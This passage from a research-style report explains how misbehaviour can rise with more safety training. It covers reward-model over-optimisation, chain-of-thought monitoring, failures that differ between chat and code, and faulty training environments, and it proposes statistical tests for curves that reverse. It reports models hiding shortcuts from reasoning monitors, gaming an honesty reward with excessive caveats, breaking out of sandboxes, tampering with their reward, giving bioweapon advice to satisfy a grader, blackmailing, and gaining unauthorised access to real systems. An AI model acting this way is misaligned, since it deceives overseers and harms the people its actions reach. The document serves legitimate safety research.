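where *α* and *β* are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1). The gain is back to zero at *d* = e^(*α*/*β*), about 2.7 times as far from the start. In their runs, *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a model that peaked at step 400 would lose its whole gain by about step 1,100.

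Random marking errors alone would not produce this fall. If the proxy score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause. One possible cause is that high scores increasingly come from responses the proxy scores too highly. Developers can look for these by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

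A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. Improving the proxy helped more. Results improved substantially when it was trained on four times as many comparisons, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

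This experiment is old, and it measured the general quality of responses, not misbehaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

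Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a proxy can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, moving the model further brings no more achievable gain and risks over-optimisation. Better data raises the limit slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. It may not carry over to safety environments whose marking schemes people or models write directly. But it is a reason to improve the judge before multiplying the compute.

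To detect over-optimisation, the developer can have both the training judge and a stronger, independent judge score the same transcripts at every dose of training. If the training judge's scores keep improving while the independent judge's scores get worse, training has gone too far. A trick that fools the training judge tends to work on many tasks, so an average over tests would probably show the decline too, unless the training judge scored those tests.

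### Shortcuts that the model stops mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

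If these percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then out of 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have discussed 888 and left 112 unmentioned. Afterwards it would have discussed about 346. Those make up 63.6% of the new total, so the total would be about 545, with about 198 unmentioned. Shortcuts overall would then have fallen by 46%, compared with 61% for those the model discussed, and hidden ones would have risen by 77%. If the percentages are instead shares of all attempts, hidden shortcuts more than tripled. In both cases, a developer who relied on the model's reasoning would have overestimated the improvement and missed more misbehaviour than before.

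Google tries to avoid this pressure. According to its safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company does not train directly against its monitors or use their output as a training signal. But this policy depends on software that keeps the model's reasoning away from the scoring, and that software can fail. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that such a failure affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such leaks to several misconfigurations in the systems that run its environments.

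A fault of this kind can create a false dose-response curve. Suppose it affects 8% of environments at random. A set of 10 environments has a 43% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 160 almost certainly contains several. The model trained on the most environments would then be the most likely to have learned to leave things out, and its reasoning would look the cleanest.

Some evidence suggests that more training doesn't automatically make models better at disguising their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study that told models to shape their reasoning, for example by answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Across more than 13 models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this ability more than tenfold. However,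 following an instruction to avoid a word is different from gradually learning to omit what a penalty discourages, and newer models may be more capable. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though its performance on hard tasks suffers somewhat.

The developer should first detect shortcuts from what the model did, such as the files it changed, and then check whether the reasoning mentions them. That gives two curves, one for all shortcuts and one for the share that the reasoning doesn't mention. An average over tests that rely on reading the reasoning would have hidden the problem, because scores on all of them would have improved.

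### Better behaviour in chat but not in code

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also tried safety training on the models that had gone from reward hacking to sabotage. Training on ordinary chat prompts made the models behave well in chat, but they remained misaligned in coding contexts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* recounts that more diverse safety training was one of the measures that worked.

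This is an incomplete improvement rather than a reversal, since the chat training did not cause the misalignment in code. It can still leave a developer worse off, because good results on chat tests may lead them to give the model too much access to tools.

Whether more of the same training would make a model's behaviour worse depends on where the misbehaviour comes from. When Anthropic investigated blackmail by its Claude 4 models, it considered two explanations. Its own training might have been accidentally rewarding such behaviour, in which case continuing the run would make the model worse. Or the behaviour might have come from the pretrained model and the safety training might have failed to remove it, in which case continuing would leave the problem roughly unchanged. Anthropic now believes that the second explanation is largely responsible.

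Capability training alongside safety training can increase misbehaviour in coding tasks. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model trained with reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training, increasingly favoured hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions. In a longer run that contains both kinds of training, misbehaviour could therefore fall in chat and rise in tasks with a visible score. The compute-matched baseline would show how much of the rise came from the capability training.

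Tests can also miss a problem because they don't include the setting in which it appears. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic says its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise misconfigured so that it has no permitted solution.

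To measure the difference between settings, the developer can write each temptation twice, once as a conversation and once as a task with tools, and run both versions at every dose of safety training. A regression with a term for dose multiplied by format can then test whether misbehaviour changes with dose at different rates in the two formats. Averaging the results would hide this difference. If misbehaviour falls from 20% to 4% on eight chat tests but rises from 20% to 26% on two coding tests, the average still falls from 20% to 8.4%.

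### One change with opposite effects

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* gives the clearest example of an effect changing direction between environments, though the experiments varied model size rather than the amount of safety training. The experimenters trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with three random seeds per model in each environment.

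Another language model played the user and rewarded whatever the user would find satisfying. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful answers. One of these, an aspiring fashion model, wanted encouragement to start smoking to stay thin. The other half gave feedback that roughly matched their real interests. A separate judge scored how harmful each response was. The main measure was the largest gap in harm scores between the two kinds of user at any point during training.

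| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Rank correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging a user's existing problem, such as substance abuse | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a user to start something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models did less harm as therapists and more harm in the other two roles. The therapy and advice environments are quite similar, so the experimenters changed the advice environment step by step to find out why the results differed. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough on its own to remove the positive correlation between size and harm. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users shifted the correlation only slightly and unreliably. Once both kinds of user also wrote in the same style, the results came close to those for therapy. The larger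 models seem to have been better at heeding explicit warnings and at noticing from a user's tone what the user wanted to hear.

The experiment shows that developers can't assume a change that helps in one environment will be harmless in another. It doesn't show that increasing safety training would reverse its effect. The evidence that earlier safety training is protective, described in the discussion of compute, comes only from the therapy environment, so the effect may not hold in the other two.

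The three correlations average +0.23. With 11 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant, so someone who saw only this average would conclude that size hardly mattered.

The result also depended on when the model was tested. Like the larger Qwen models, the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters started with no gap between the two kinds of user, and it showed no increase during the first half of the 300 training steps. The gap then widened sharply and ended up larger than those of the two smallest models. A developer who stopped at step 150 would have wrongly grouped this model with those whose gap does not grow. The useful measurements are therefore a separate curve for each environment and several checkpoints within each run.

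### Environments that reward the wrong thing

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned two unwanted habits. It addressed notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, after training in environments where the prompt mentioned a reviewer. It also kept exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

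The honesty reward shows how safety training can itself make behaviour worse. With more of this training, a model could keep scoring higher on honesty while its answers became less useful. Its scores on tests marked in a similar way would also rise, and so would the average of those scores. A test made of questions whose answers are certain would reveal the problem, because every caveat in the model's responses would be unnecessary and easy to count.

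Rolling back a run also makes the training dose harder to measure. The discarded days of training used compute but contributed nothing to the final model, and the environments differed before and after the rollback. A study that includes such a run should report the compute spent separately from the training that the final model kept.

By the spring, Anthropic was building environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it returned them to training only after repairing them. This figure may overstate the share that taught the model to cheat, because a broken task may teach it nothing. It may also understate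 the share with faults, because Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and that other flawed environments had escaped detection.

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (the closed system it was supposed to stay in), attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The model did not go nearly as far before this training, so the hackable environments are the likely cause. The experiment doesn't show what happens when only a tenth of the training environments are flawed. Shen's results with conflict tasks suggest that a low share might only delay the damage, but they come from one small model.

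Flawed environments make misbehaviour rise with the training dose if they are more common in later batches than in earlier ones. Suppose 2 of a developer's first 40 environments reward cheating, and 24 of the next 120, built in a hurry, do too. The flawed share rises from 5% to 16% as the dose grows. The developer can detect this by reviewing a random sample from each batch. If 10% of a batch is flawed, a sample of 30 will include at least one flawed environment 96% of the time, although the reviewer still has to recognise it. To test whether the flawed environments caused the rise, the developer can train a second model on the same dose, with sound environments in their place.

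An average across tests may hide this kind of damage. If the model learned to cheat in coding tasks and most of the tests are conversations, the one or two tests that show the cheating will have little effect on the average. Anthropic caught the February problem in what the model wrote during training, and a developer who waits for the held-out results may discover a similar problem much later.

### Reporting a curve that may turn back

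A study should show the curve for every test, with confidence intervals, before it gives any average. It should also count significant losses as well as gains, and apply the same correction for multiple comparisons to both. OpenAI's beneficial-trait study counted both and found 3 significant losses, which its average alone would have hidden. Small tests can miss real losses, so readers also need to know how large a loss each test could have detected.

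The developer should then test whether each curve really changes direction. The usual trend test is unsuitable for this, as the invented results below illustrate. Each model had 2,000 independent trials.

| Safety environments | Incidents | Rate | Best fit that never rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 24 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 160 | 48 | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The trend test gives a p-value below 0.001 for a fall in misbehaviour, even though the rate doubled between the models trained on 40 and 160 environments. Comparing just those two models gives a p-value of 0.004 for the rise, which overstates the evidence because the developer picked the lowest point after seeing the results.

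A fairer test starts from the assumption that misbehaviour never rises with the dose. The developer finds the best-fitting curve that obeys this rule, and uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much worse it fits than the observed rates. Here, that curve gives the last two models the same rate. The developer then simulates many experiments in which all four models have the same true rate, the case in which chance most easily produces an apparent rise. The never-rising curve fits at least as badly as it does here in about 2% of these simulations, so the p-value for a reversal is about 0.02 before correcting for the number of tests.

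Adding a squared term to the regression is a less reliable method, because the term can be significant when the curve only levels off. If the last model had also had 24 incidents, the curve would have flattened without rising, but the squared term would still have been significant (p of about 0.04). The formula from Gao and colleagues can help estimate where a curve turns once the developer has good evidence that it does. With only a few doses, the estimate will depend heavily on the formula chosen.

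Because this test covers only four models, the developer needs to repeat the runs at 40 and 160 environments before concluding that the extra environments made behaviour worse. If possible, the developer should also train a model on more than 160 environments.
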